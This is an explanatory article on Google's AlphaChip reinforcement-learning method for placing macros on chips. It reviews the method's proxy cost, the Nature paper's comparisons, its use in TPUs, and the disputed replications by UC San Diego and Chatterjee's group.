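# AlphaChip and its controversy: what AI-made chip layouts show about AI speeding up hardware progress

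## How AlphaChip places a chip's components, and the feedback loop it is cited for

AlphaChip is Google's machine-learning method for deciding where the large components of a computer chip should go. Google researchers described it in a 2020 preprint and in *Nature* in 2021. Google has used it on several generations of its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip for training and running AI models. People often cite it as an early example of AI improving the hardware that AI runs on. Critics inside and outside Google dispute that it beats older methods.

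The argument for this feedback loop goes back to the preprint *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In it, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2020) wrote that chips take years to design, so designers have to guess what machine-learning models will look like two to five years ahead. If AI could shorten the design cycle, they argued, hardware could keep closer to AI research, with "each fueling advances in the other". In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) put more weight on quality than on speed, and predicted that more powerful AI-designed hardware would drive progress in AI. The two lead authors, Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie, have since founded a company, Ricursive Intelligence, on the same idea. In an interview for the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital, *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to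 Shape The Future*, Mirhoseini called this loop recursive self-improvement, in which better chips bring the next generation of AI sooner and that AI helps to design better chips.

This hardware feedback loop has three links:

1. AI improves a chip.
2. The better chip improves AI.
3. The better AI improves the next chip.

The loop closes only if all three links hold, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. For example, a layout program could make every TPU a little better even if the models that run on those TPUs never produce a better layout program. AlphaChip therefore has to be judged on each link separately. How far it supports the first depends on what the method does and what it replaces.

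### Where floorplanning sits in chip design

A chip begins as a specification of what it must compute, how fast and on how much power. Architects work out the main units, and engineers then describe the circuit in code at the register transfer level, which sets out how data move between storage elements from one clock tick to the next. A synthesis program translates that code into a netlist, which lists the components and the wires that connect them. Floorplanning then assigns the first positions, those of the large components. Next come placement of the small logic elements, wiring to distribute the clock signal, and routing, which draws all the other wires. After more optimization and checking, the company sends the finished design to the factory, a step called tape-out. Placing the large components is only one of these many steps, but Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Reinforcement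 Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, describe it as the foundation for all the physical steps after it, so a poor choice there can harm the later work.

Google's engineers divide a TPU into dozens of blocks, such as a memory subsystem or a compute unit, and each block belongs to one engineer or a small team. AlphaChip works on one block at a time. The TPU blocks in the *Nature* paper each contain up to a few hundred macros and millions of standard cells. A macro is a large pre-designed component, usually a memory array, that must be placed as a unit. A standard cell is a tiny logic gate. A program can position standard cells quite accurately by treating them as points with no area, but macros are too large for that approximation. Mirhoseini and colleagues estimate that 1,000 items can be arranged on a 1,000-cell grid in more than 10^2,500 ways, compared with about 10^360 positions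 in the board game Go.

Engineers judge a layout by its final chip metrics, which are the wire length, power, timing and area they measure after the design tool has placed and routed the whole block. Timing slack is how early or late a signal arrives relative to its deadline. "Worst" slack is the slack on the single worst path, and "total" slack adds up the slack on all the late ones.

A commercial tool can take up to 72 hours to make these measurements for one placement, according to Mirhoseini and colleagues, and their kind of learning system needs tens of thousands of examples. At 72 hours each, 10,000 evaluations run one after another would take 82 years. The system therefore needs a substitute score it can compute in milliseconds, and much of AlphaChip's design follows from that need.

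### From netlist to layout

AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself so that actions with higher rewards become more likely. Ariane, an open-source processor that Google used as its public test case, is a convenient example of a block to place. Google's version has 133 macros and about 83,000 standard cells.

To shrink the problem, a partitioning program first groups the standard cells into clusters, keeping the wires between clusters as few as it can. On Ariane this leaves 799 clusters. Circuit Training, the code that Google released in 2022, also uses rough cell positions from the synthesis tool to form the clusters, which later became a point of dispute. The software then lays a grid over the canvas, the chip designers' term for the area of the block. The grid has at most 128 rows and 128 columns, and in Google's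 experiments it averaged about 30 of each. The centre of a macro must sit on the centre of a grid cell, so placing a macro means choosing from a finite list of positions, like choosing a move in a board game. For this reason, Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, the 2024 post that introduced the name AlphaChip, compares the method to the company's Go and chess programs.

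Next, the circuit has to be turned into numbers that a neural network can use. AlphaChip does this with a graph neural network, a type of network for data that consist of nodes and connections. The nodes here are the macros and the clusters. Each starts with a vector, a list of numbers that records its type, width, height, position and connections. The network then repeats two updates:

*e*ᵢⱼ = fc(*v*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ, *w*ᵢⱼ)

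*v*ᵢ = mean of *e*ᵢⱼ over all neighbours *j*

A small trained layer (fc) first computes a vector for the connection between nodes *i* and *j* from the two nodes' vectors and a trained weight *w*. Each node's vector then becomes the average of the vectors on its connections. After a few rounds of these two steps, a macro's vector contains information about components several wires away. Google's team first trained this part on a separate task, predicting the scores of 10,000 existing placements. They then removed the prediction layer and kept the rest as the front end of the placement system.

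A policy network takes in the encoded state of the partly filled block, the identity of the next macro and general facts about the circuit, and gives a probability for every grid cell. A mask rules out any cell where the macro would overlap another or push the local density above a limit, which Google set at 0.6. The software picks one of the remaining cells at random according to the probabilities, puts the macro there and goes on to the next, making 133 such moves for Ariane. It places the largest macros first because a large one left until late might not fit anywhere.

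After placing the macros, AlphaChip positions the clusters with an older technique, force-directed placement, which treats the wires as springs. Connected clusters pull on each other, overlapping ones push apart, and the program moves each cluster a little at a time in the direction of the net force on it.

The system then receives a reward equal to the negative of the proxy cost, a quick score that stands in for the final chip metrics. Every earlier move earns zero. A standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization, uses the reward to adjust the networks, and the cycle starts again from an empty canvas. Chen and colleagues see it as a weakness that feedback comes only after the last macro, because the system then needs many attempts to find out which moves helped. A later method, MaskPlace, gives a partial score after each macro instead.

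When training ends, the software snaps the chosen layout's macros to the block's power grid and fixes them in place. A commercial design tool then places the real standard cells, so AlphaChip never produces a complete layout on its own. The cluster positions are used only to calculate the score.

### The proxy cost

The formula adds three estimates, two of them with weights:

**proxy cost = wire length + γ × density + λ × congestion**

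Lower is better. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, set out how Google's released code computes each term. For wire length, the code draws the smallest rectangle around all the components that share a connection and adds its width to its height. It averages this over all connections and divides by the width plus the height of the canvas. Density is the average over the most crowded 10% of grid cells. Congestion estimates how much of the wiring capacity in each cell the routes will use up and the macros will block, and averages the worst 5% of the values. (The *Nature* version averaged the worst 10%.)

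Google's own reference run on Ariane shows the arithmetic. In Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2025), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, the three components of that run appear as 0.098 for wire length, 0.511 for density and 0.868 for congestion. With both weights at 0.5:

0.098 + 0.5 × 0.511 + 0.5 × 0.868 ≈ 0.787

Congestion supplies more than half of this total and wire length only about an eighth. These shares depend on the weights, which have changed over time, so two proxy costs are comparable only when their weights match. The 2020 preprint had no density term, only the upper limit on density. The *Nature* paper set the density and congestion weights to 0.01 each. Circuit Training came with 1.0 for density and 0.5 for congestion, and a Google engineer later advised the San Diego group to use 0.5 for both. With the *Nature* weights, and assuming the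 components are on the same scale, the Ariane total would fall to about 0.112, and wire length would make up 88% of it.

The formula includes neither power nor timing. Mirhoseini and colleagues use wire length as a stand-in for both, since shorter wires tend to use less power and carry signals sooner. Goldie recalled in the Sequoia Capital interview that the TPU engineers were "kind of angry" when the researchers first showed them results that gave only estimated wire length. The engineers wanted routed wire length, congestion, timing violations, power and area. One of them then wrote a fast estimate of congestion, which went into the cost function. Later tests found that the proxy cost only weakly matched the final chip metrics.

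### Pre-training and fine-tuning

AlphaChip can start on a block with untrained networks, but Google prefers to train it in two stages. In pre-training, the system trains on other blocks so that its networks learn something useful about circuits in general. In fine-tuning, it continues training on the target block alone. For the *Nature* experiments, pre-training covered 20 TPU blocks and took 48 hours on 20 workers, each with one Nvidia graphics processor and ten ordinary processors. Fine-tuning took up to six hours on 16 workers. The paper's headline claim of a floorplan "in under six hours" counts only fine-tuning, which is reasonable if one round of pre-training serves many later blocks but less so if it serves a few. The pre-trained system can also skip fine-tuning and produce a layout in under a second.

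Pre-training on more blocks should make AlphaChip better at placement, and Mirhoseini also describes this as self-improvement. It differs from the third link of the hardware feedback loop because the gain comes from training on more circuits and would appear even if the hardware AlphaChip runs on stayed the same.

### The methods it competes with

A human engineer draws up a floorplan, runs it through commercial design tools, waits for the evaluation, and then revises the floorplan. Sometimes the engineer asks colleagues upstream to change the circuit itself. According to Google, this process goes on for months.

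Simulated annealing, a search method from the 1980s, starts with some arrangement of macros and randomly swaps, shifts or flips them. It keeps every change that lowers the cost. It also keeps some that raise the cost, often at first and more rarely as the search proceeds, so that it does not get stuck early in a mediocre layout. Annealing can minimize the same proxy cost as AlphaChip, which makes it the most direct comparison, but it has no way to carry over what worked on one block to the next.

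**RePlAce**, an academic program, treats components as electric charges that repel one another, with larger components carrying more charge. It moves them all at once, following the slope of a smooth function that balances crowding against wire length. This limits the method, because congestion and timing are hard to express as a smooth function. Its authors include Chung-Kuan Cheng and Andrew Kahng, the professors at the University of California, San Diego, who later led the main attempt to replicate AlphaChip.

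**Commercial placers** are placement programs from companies that sell chip-design software, and their inner workings are mostly secret. The one that matters most here is Cadence's Concurrent Macro Placer, which positions macros and standard cells together. Cheng and colleagues note that it has been part of Cadence's Innovus design tool since the 2019 versions.

That date seems to conflict with the *Nature* paper's opening claim that floorplanning "has defied automation" for five decades. Researchers had been writing placement programs since the 1960s. The early programs split circuits into ever smaller pieces, later ones used annealing, and from the 1990s more of them used mathematical optimizers of the kind that led to RePlAce. Read fairly, the claim means that none of these programs had removed the engineer from the process, which is true. But placement was already partly automatic before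 AlphaChip, and even the "manual" layouts in Google's comparison came from engineers who worked with a commercial tool. The first link of the loop therefore depends on how much AlphaChip adds to what engineers could already do with existing software.

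## Google's evidence: the Nature experiments and use in TPUs

Google supports its claims about AlphaChip with a published experiment, an internal blind study and a list of chips that contain AlphaChip layouts. Almost all of this evidence comes from circuits that only Google can inspect, so its strength depends on what Google measured and how much it has disclosed.

### The comparison in *Nature*

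In the main experiment, Mirhoseini and colleagues pre-trained AlphaChip on 20 TPU blocks and fine-tuned it on five other TPU blocks. Ariane, the public test case, appears only in smaller side experiments, so nobody outside Google can repeat the main comparison on the same circuits.

Google compared AlphaChip's layouts with RePlAce's and with those its engineers had refined over several months for the production design of the previous TPU. A commercial tool completed the layouts from AlphaChip and RePlAce. The TPU team supplied the figures for its own layouts and may have used a slightly different version of the tool. All the figures come from a stage when the tool had planned only the approximate routes of the wires, before detailed routing and clock wiring, so they are not quite final chip metrics.

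Each cell below gives AlphaChip's figure, then the human layout's, then RePlAce's. Lower is better throughout.

| Block | Worst slack (ps late) | Total slack (ns late) | Power (W) | Wire length (m) | Area (mm²) | Horizontal congestion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 / 136 / 374 | 23.3 / 47.6 / 233.7 | 3.59 / 3.74 / 3.70 | 51.29 / 51.12 / 52.14 | 1.682 / 1.681 / 1.693 | 0.34 / 0.13 / 1.82 |
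| 2 | 59 / 75 / 97 | 170 / 98.1 / 6.6 | 3.13 / 3.56 / 3.52 | 59.11 / 62.92 / 61.07 | 0.695 / 0.830 / 0.786 | 0.45 / 0.23 / 1.58 |
| 3 | 11 / 18 / 193 | 2.2 / 0.2 / 3.9 | 1.38 / 1.42 / 1.36 | 20.80 / 20.74 / 18.84 | 0.868 / 0.870 / 0.867 | 0.04 / 0.22 / 0.19 |
| 4 | 52 / 58 / 58 | 0.7 / 17.9 / 11.2 | 2.21 / 2.17 / 2.21 | 28.50 / 29.16 / 27.37 | 0.943 / 0.948 / 0.944 | 0.03 / 0.00 / 0.03 |
| 5 | 68 / 107 / 156 | 141.0 / 97.2 / 254.6 | 3.28 / 3.23 / 3.24 | 36.59 / 37.99 / 31.83 | 1.472 / 1.481 / 1.477 | 0.01 / 0.00 / 0.01 |

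Of the three methods, AlphaChip had the best worst-case slack on all five blocks but the best total slack on only two. On Block 2, its total slack was the worst by a wide margin. None of its paths there was more than 59 picoseconds late, so at least about 2,900 paths must have been late to reach the total of 170 nanoseconds. RePlAce's slowest path on that block was later, but as few as 69 late paths could account for its total.

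AlphaChip's layouts used less power than the human layouts on three blocks and up to 2% more on the other two. Their wires were shorter on three blocks and about 0.3% longer on two. Much of the average gain comes from Block 2, where AlphaChip's layout used 12% less power and 6% less wire. The average power saving is 3.1% over all five blocks and 0.9% without Block 2. The paper's claim that AlphaChip "outperforms or matches" human layouts on these measures is fair if a 2% difference counts as a match.

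RePlAce produced shorter wires than AlphaChip on Blocks 3, 4 and 5. Mirhoseini and colleagues consider a layout unusable, whatever its wire length, if its worst slack is well above 150 picoseconds or its congestion is above 1%. This rules out RePlAce's layouts for Blocks 1, 2 and 3. Its layouts for Blocks 4 and 5 roughly met the limits, with wires 4% and 13% shorter than AlphaChip's and about the same power, but worse timing.

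Researchers dispute whether Google tested RePlAce fairly. Igor Markov, a longtime placement researcher at Synopsys, which sells competing software, objects in *The False Dawn* (2023) that Google ran RePlAce on clustered standard cells, although its designers meant it to move the cells individually. Mirhoseini and colleagues found that clustering improved RePlAce's results. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean add in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), a reply to critics, that they had consulted Andrew Kahng, one of RePlAce's creators, about the settings. But Google left RePlAce's timing-driven mode off, and AlphaChip's lead is clearest in timing.

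Markov also doubts that five blocks are enough. A handful of paths often determine a block's timing, and a small shift of one macro can change it a lot. Google tested for noise by fine-tuning on Ariane eight times with different random seeds, and the proxy cost hardly changed. But the proxy cost has no timing term, so the test doesn't show how much the timing varied. Still, AlphaChip beat the engineers on worst slack in all five blocks, which would have a 1 in 32 chance of happening if the two were evenly matched on each block. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, though worst slack is one of seven metrics in the paper's table, and the results on most of the others are mixed.

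The claim about area is weaker. The paper's abstract lists chip area among the measures on which AlphaChip equals or beats humans, but Markov points out that neither the block nor its macros changed size. Goldie and colleagues say they treat area as a fixed limit and do not optimize it, which leaves the 16% difference on Block 2 unexplained.

Mirhoseini and colleagues also tried simulated annealing on the same five blocks. They ran it with 80 combinations of settings and seeds for 18 hours and kept the best results. On average, the annealing layouts had 14.4% more estimated wire length and 24.1% more estimated congestion than AlphaChip's, even though annealing had more computing time by Google's reckoning. The paper gives only these quick estimates for annealing, with no timing, power or routed wire length. Other teams later got much better results from annealing.

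### Six hours against months

The advertised six hours don't include the 48 hours of pre-training, which took 960 worker-hours, compared with at most 96 for fine-tuning a block. Divided among the five test blocks, pre-training adds 192 worker-hours to each, tripling the computation per block. It would add only 38 per block if divided among 25, the number Google later placed with AlphaChip in a single TPU. Even the full 54 hours is short compared with months of human work, so the omission matters mainly in comparisons with other software, such as RePlAce, which finished in under an hour on one processor.

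Pre-training saves time on the next block. On Ariane, the pre-trained system reached a good layout more than 30 hours sooner than one that started from scratch. On four TPU blocks and Ariane, it also reached a lower proxy cost after 12 hours of fine-tuning than the version trained from scratch reached in 24. It is less certain that pre-training improves the finished layout. Cheng and colleagues note that the *Nature* paper includes no test of how pre-training affects timing, power or routed wire length. They also cite documentation from January 2022 in which Google described results on Ariane without pre-training as "comparable or better" than the paper's results with it.

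The figures for how long human designers take are less precise. In the 2020 preprint, Mirhoseini and colleagues put the work at several weeks per block. The *Nature* abstract gives months, but the caption under a picture of one TPU layout in the same paper gives several weeks. Tech Design Forum's *AI’s design speedups, with and without machine learning* reported on an earlier Google talk in which the figures were six to eight weeks for a human team and 24 hours for the software.

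Markov objects that Google never itemised this time. It might include changes to what the circuit does, idle periods or waits for slow tools, and Google did not describe the engineers' experience or how hard they worked on each block. Waiting alone could account for much of the time, since 18 evaluations in a row, at the maximum of 72 hours each, take almost eight weeks. AlphaChip does not speed up evaluations, so it can save those weeks only if engineers need fewer rounds, and the paper does not report the number of rounds for either side. There is good evidence that AlphaChip produces a usable macro layout in hours, but the experiment did not measure how many weeks this takes off a chip's schedule.

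### The blind study of May 2020

The *Nature* paper does not compare AlphaChip with a commercial placer, which an engineer could have used instead. Google had made that comparison privately in May 2020. Goldie and colleagues describe it in a footnote to their 2024 reply.

In the study, Google removed the labels from layouts that AlphaChip, human experts and two leading commercial placers had produced for each of 20 TPU blocks. The engineer responsible for each block ranked its layouts using only their final quality metrics. A panel of seven physical design experts then reviewed the rankings and ties before anyone learned which method had produced each layout. AlphaChip beat one commercial placer on 13 blocks, lost on 4 and tied on 3. It beat the other on 15, lost on 1 and tied on 4. It also came first more often than the human experts did, but Goldie and colleagues don't give the counts for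 that comparison.

This is probably Google's best evidence that AlphaChip added something to the software of its day. The people who would have to work with the layouts ranked them without knowing whose they were, and the scores were lopsided. If each untied contest were a coin toss, a result of 13 to 4 or better would come up about 2.5% of the time, and 15 to 1 far less often.

Google has released little detail about this result. Goldie and colleagues do not name the placers or give the metrics for any block, so readers cannot tell whether AlphaChip won by 10% or by a tiny margin. They also do not say who ran the commercial tools or with what settings, which can greatly affect the results. Nor do they say whether AlphaChip was pre-trained on any of the 20 blocks. The result applies to the 2020 versions of the tools, which their makers have since had years to improve.

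Goldie and colleagues attribute the silence to the vendors' standard licences, which prohibit public comparisons. This constraint is real, but a vendor can lift it. Cheng and colleagues published results for Cadence's placer, and Cadence let them release the scripts they used to measure final chip metrics.

### Layouts in manufactured chips

According to Goldie and colleagues, Google taped out 10 AlphaChip layouts in TPU v5e in August 2020, 15 in TPU v5p in September 2021 and 25 in Trillium, the sixth-generation TPU, in October 2022. In March 2024 it adopted seven for Axion, a general-purpose data-centre processor. They say other Alphabet hardware that they cannot yet disclose also uses the method. Their list includes no TPU later than Trillium, the newest one public when they wrote.

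There is little reason to doubt that these layouts exist. Kahng, who later led the main attempt to replicate AlphaChip, accepted in 2022 that Google had used it in TPU v5. His *For the Record*, a statement to colleagues in chip design, called this "unquestionably true" based on conversations with Google engineers.

The size of the improvement is harder to establish. Google DeepMind charted the average wire length AlphaChip saved in each of the three TPU generations, compared with the TPU team's own layouts, and Goldie and colleagues say the saving grew each time. These averages are less useful because Google didn't say whether they include the blocks for which the team kept its own layout. The *Nature* paper gives figures for only one specific comparison of this sort, in which AlphaChip used 55.42 metres of wire on a recent TPU block and the human expert used 57.07, a saving of 2.9%.

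The human layouts used as a baseline have also changed. AlphaChip tends to arrange macros in a ring around the standard cells, whereas engineers had preferred straighter and more symmetrical patterns. Tech Design Forum reported from the Google talk that the engineers on TPU v4 adopted similar shapes after seeing the software's output. AlphaChip may therefore have improved some layouts that count as human work, so comparing it with those layouts would understate its effect.

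Goldie and Mirhoseini argued in a 2023 statement, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023), that manufacture at this scale of miniaturization is validation "far beyond" that of almost any paper. Manufacture does show that AlphaChip produces layouts that professionals can finish and use, because a layout that broke its timing or congestion limits could not have gone to the factory. But the factory builds only one version of each block, so manufacture doesn't show how AlphaChip's layout compares with the one that annealing or a commercial placer would have produced, which is the comparison in dispute.

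Markov, one of the critics, has also raised the possibility that Google used AlphaChip in its TPUs as "dogfooding", the industry's word for a company using its own product partly to promote it. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd, arguing that TPUs are a multi-billion-dollar project and that Google cares far more about the chips than about a research paper. They also say they had to work for a long time to win the TPU team's trust, even after AlphaChip was beating human experts on the metrics.

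Their answer is convincing against the idea that Google knowingly put bad layouts into its chips, especially since the number of blocks AlphaChip laid out rose from 10 to 25 over two generations. It is less convincing against the milder objection that AlphaChip may only have been about as good as the best alternative. If so, Google would lose almost nothing by choosing its in-house tool, and could have used it for more blocks because engineers had grown familiar with it or because it saved labour. The deployments make it likely that AlphaChip is useful to Google, but they do not show whether that is because it produces better chips or because it makes design work cheaper.

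Evidence from outside Google is weaker. MediaTek, a large chip designer in Taiwan, says it has extended AlphaChip for its most advanced chips, and Google DeepMind says the extended version improved power, performance and area. MediaTek says it combined AlphaChip with "the industry's best practices" but gives no figures, so AlphaChip's share of any gain is unknown.

### *Nature*'s investigation and the addendum

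Kahng was one of the paper's reviewers for *Nature* from November 2020 to March 2021. He recalls giving some weight to assurances that Google had used the method in the TPU v5 tape-out and that the researchers would share their code on reasonable request. He then wrote the journal's commentary on the paper, saying the results "can indeed seem magical" to veterans of the field, as the magazine Communications of the ACM later reported. Kahng had agreed to write it on the understanding that readers would be able to see the reviews, but an editor afterwards told him that the researchers had opted out of publishing them. He attributed this to confidential material in their replies. The reviews were public by April 2022.

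By then other researchers were questioning the results. On 20 September 2023, *Nature* attached a note to the paper warning that its performance claims "have been called into question" and that the editors were investigating. The next day the journal retracted Kahng's commentary. According to Retraction Watch, the retraction notice said he had changed his assessment of the work since publication.

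*Nature* then had the paper peer reviewed a second time. Goldie and colleagues quote an April 2024 letter in which Karl Ziemelis, the journal's chief physical sciences editor, told them that "there is little that actually needs correcting" and proposed an addendum instead of a correction. The journal published the addendum in September 2024 and removed its warning. This is evidence against the misconduct accusations, because editors who had found fabricated results would be very unlikely to let the paper stand. It is weaker evidence that AlphaChip beats other software, because a review of the paper does not supply the comparisons that the paper lacked.

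The addendum added details about the method. The most contested was Google's use of commercial software to make a starting arrangement of the chip's components. The Register (2023) had reported that the San Diego researchers learned of this step only gradually, while trying to replicate the work. Goldie and colleagues say that Google used the arrangement only to even out the sizes of the standard-cell clusters, that AlphaChip never had access to it, and that the released code's documentation has covered the step since June 2022.

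To show that the starting arrangement was unnecessary, Google placed one block from a sixth-generation TPU with and without it. Without it, wire length fell by 0.8%, but worst and total slack became 4% to 5% worse. Goldie and colleagues read this as no loss of performance, which is reasonable for that block. It may not hold for others because, as a reader's comment under Communications of the ACM's *Updates Spark Uproar* explains, the block was new to the debate, had between a quarter and a twelfth as much wire as those in the original paper, and was so sparsely filled that a poor layout would have been hard to produce.

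Alongside the addendum, Google released a version of AlphaChip already pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks, so outsiders could skip the first stage of training. It did not release the blocks or publish results on the public test circuits that placement researchers normally use, though *Communications of the ACM* asked for such results. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told the magazine that people could not call Google's claims wrong, but that Google could have published such evidence. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues still found that neither the data nor the code was fully available, so outside researchers have had to test AlphaChip on other circuits.

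## Attempts to replicate the result, and the dispute over them

Google employees outside the AlphaChip team were the first to test the method against stronger alternatives. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, tested it in 2023. After Google objected to how they ran the test, they did a larger one, and a journal accepted their paper on it in December 2025.

### "Stronger Baselines"

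Satrajit Chatterjee was a senior engineering manager at Google whose job included evaluating its chip-design research. He wrote *Stronger Baselines for Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning in Chip Placement* with Markov and four others. In March 2022 someone posted a copy of the manuscript online without the authors' names, but the TILOS AI Institute, which hosts the San Diego group's code, lists all six.

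They argued that the *Nature* paper had compared AlphaChip with a weak version of simulated annealing. According to Markov's *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024), the published version of *The False Dawn*, they added two kinds of move to the annealing program and gave it a better starting arrangement and the same computing time as AlphaChip. They then ran both methods on 20 TPU blocks and on 17 public IBM circuits, a test that one of *Nature*'s reviewers had requested. Annealing typically reached a lower proxy cost in less time.

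On the IBM circuits, AlphaChip's estimated wire length was about 20% longer than its rivals', and on one circuit it was 60% longer than RePlAce's. Markov attributes this to AlphaChip's coarse grid, which spreads small macros apart. The IBM circuits date from 2004, and estimated wire length is only one part of a layout's quality. The TPU comparison is therefore more interesting, but no outside group has been able to repeat it.

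Google refused to publish the manuscript. Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president at Google Research, said it "did not meet our standards for publication", in a statement quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Google researchers fired after questioning AI*. Goldie and colleagues say that an independent committee at Google found that the experiments did not support the conclusions. The committee also doubted the manuscript's figures for AlphaChip, because another team had reproduced the original results. Goldie and colleagues also say they gave the committee one-line scripts with which AlphaChip beat the improved annealing. They do not publish the scripts or the scores, so outsiders can't tell whether Chatterjee's group ran AlphaChip badly. Chatterjee alleges that the committee's chairs were subordinates of Jeff Dean, a senior co-author of the *Nature* paper.

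Google fired Chatterjee in March 2022 and would not say why, Reuters reported in *Google faces internal battle over research on AI to speed chip design*, carried by The Standard. Goldie told the New York Times that he had harassed her and Mirhoseini for years by spreading misinformation about them. Chatterjee's lawyer, Laurie Burgess, denied this and denied that he had leaked the manuscript.

Chatterjee sued in May 2022. In Ortiz Law Office's *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023), his lawyers call him a whistleblower and describe Google's claims to have revolutionized chip layout as fraudulent. Google called the matter "a disagreement between scientists", according to Bloomberg News' *Fired Google AI Engineer's Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead* (2023). In July 2023 a California judge tentatively allowed his wrongful-termination and whistleblower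 claims to proceed. The ruling concerned whether he had alleged enough to continue, not whether anyone had committed fraud. Goldie and colleagues cite a Google investigator's sworn statement that Chatterjee suspected fraud but said he had no evidence of it.

### The 2023 study at UC San Diego

Outsiders could test AlphaChip only after Google released Circuit Training in 2022. Cheng and colleagues ran that code on Ariane and two larger open-source designs, BlackParrot with 220 macros and MemPool Group with 324. They laid out each design for two generations of manufacturing process, 45 nm and the newer 12 nm. They compared AlphaChip with RePlAce, human experts, Cadence's placer and an annealing program they wrote from the description in "Stronger Baselines". A Cadence tool then completed every layout, including the detailed routing the *Nature* comparison had left out.

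In Markov's summary of the results, Cadence's placer did best, followed by annealing and then AlphaChip. He told Communications of the ACM that AlphaChip had taken 32 hours, annealing 12.5 hours and Cadence's placer three minutes. Patrick Madden, a chip-design researcher at Binghamton University, used the San Diego figures to add AlphaChip to a long-running comparison of academic tools on 18 chips. On average, AlphaChip needed 35% more wire than RePlAce, and annealing needed 17% more. Cheng and Kahng helped create RePlAce and so have a stake in it, but Cadence's placer did best in their own study.

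Goldie and colleagues replied that the San Diego group had not tested the method described in the *Nature* paper. Their most important objection was that the group had skipped pre-training, which they compared to judging the Go program AlphaGo by a version that had not been trained on any games. Markov answered that Google had not released a pre-trained model and had said in its instructions that results did not depend on one. Goldie and colleagues said that users could always have pre-trained the code on their own circuits. The San Diego group had followed the instructions, but the objection was still good, because AlphaChip's main claimed advantage is that it learns from earlier blocks.

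The next two objections were that the San Diego group used too little computing power and did not train its networks for long enough. The group used 26 collectors, the processes that make trial placements for the networks to learn from, while the *Nature* team used 512. It also used eight graphics processors instead of 16. Goldie and colleagues examined the four training curves that the group had posted and judged that two runs were still improving when they ended and two had gone wrong partway through. Markov quotes the group's reply that longer training improved some final chip metrics, worsened others and did not change the ranking.

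Goldie and colleagues also called the 45 nm and 12 nm processes unrepresentative. Below 10 nm, factories often print a layer in several passes, and wiring congestion then appears at lower densities. The weights in the proxy cost may therefore need adjusting for older processes. They say Google engineers had told the San Diego group this.

Their last objection, that the group had re-implemented Google's code, is weaker. Cheng and colleagues rewrote two functions that Google had released only in compiled form, but they used the rewritten versions to run annealing and used Google's code to run AlphaChip.

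Goldie and colleagues also complained that the San Diego group had not sent them the circuit files for the 45 nm tests despite more than ten requests. This was awkward for the group, which had criticized Google for withholding data.

### Markov's meta-analysis

Markov's 2024 article combines the findings of "Stronger Baselines" and the 2023 San Diego study, and contains no new experiments. Markov concludes that AlphaChip is worse than human designers, annealing and commercial software. He also accuses the *Nature* team of cherry-picking and misreporting, and says they probably let test circuits leak into the training data. Goldie and colleagues deny all of this and say that Markov offers no evidence for it.

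They also complain that Markov did not disclose being an author of "Stronger Baselines", which the article attributes to "Google Team 2", or working for a competitor, Synopsys. The omission matters because Markov's argument depends on agreement between "three nonoverlapping groups of researchers", and readers could not know that Markov belonged to one of them. It doesn't affect the validity of the San Diego measurements. The ACM, which publishes the magazine, later attached an expression of concern to the article, saying that it was investigating the content and "transparency of disclosure". The notice was still there in 2026.

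### The 2025 retest

Cheng and colleagues designed their second study around Google's objections.

| Google's objection | 2023 study | 2025 retest |
|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | Trained from scratch | Also fine-tuned Google's released pre-trained model |
| Too little computing | 26 collectors | 256 collectors |
| Training cut short | 200 iterations | 400 iterations, with repeat runs after failures |
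| Old technologies | 45 nm and 12 nm | Added 7 nm |
| Re-implemented code | Rewritten functions ran the annealing | Google's program scored every finished layout |

The retest still had half the collectors and half the graphics processors of the *Nature* experiments. This probably slowed the training more than it worsened the layouts. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2022 paper in which Google researchers found that extra collectors speed up training without improving the result, and they let AlphaChip run for days instead of six hours. They also checked their set-up on Google's public version of Ariane. The pre-trained model reached a proxy cost of 0.761, better than the 0.787 from Google's own reference run, so they probably weren't running the software badly.

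They also strengthened annealing. Eighty copies of the program searched in parallel, and at regular intervals the best eight layouts replaced all the others. The search used a quarter as many processors as the 2023 version.

The table compares the methods on BlackParrot, a fairly large block, at 45 nm. "AlphaChip" here means Google's pre-trained model after fine-tuning. Lower values are better in every column.

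| Method | Routed wire (m) | Power (W) | Worst slack (ps late) | Total slack (ns late) | Proxy cost | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip | 33.2 | 4.57 | 230 | 1,487 | 0.970 | 21,507 |
| AlphaChip from scratch | 47.8 | 4.82 | 205 | 1,203 | 1.057 | 19,068 |
| Annealing | 28.9 | 4.51 | 230 | 3,013 | 0.878 | 896 |
| RePlAce | 26.9 | 4.49 | 191 | 868 | 1.151 | 0.3 |
| Human expert | 25.9 | 4.47 | 97 | 322 | 1.263 | – |
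| Cadence's placer | 23.1 | 4.43 | 144 | 356 | 1.024 | 2.6 |

In these CPU-hour figures, one graphics processor equals ten ordinary ones, as in the *Nature* paper. AlphaChip ran for 64 hours on the equivalent of 336 processors, or about 21,500 CPU-hours. That is 24 times as much as annealing used and about 8,000 times as much as Cadence's placer, whose layout had 30% less wire and much better timing. The power saving was only 3%, so a big difference in wire length can have a small effect on the finished chip. The human experts needed less than 12 hours for each design, compared with the weeks or months in Google's account, but they placed macros only once and did not take a block through repeated revisions.

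Cheng and colleagues tested each of the three designs at 45, 12 and 7 nm. Cadence's placer used 9% to 34% less wire than AlphaChip in all nine cases. Annealing used less wire than AlphaChip in seven of them.

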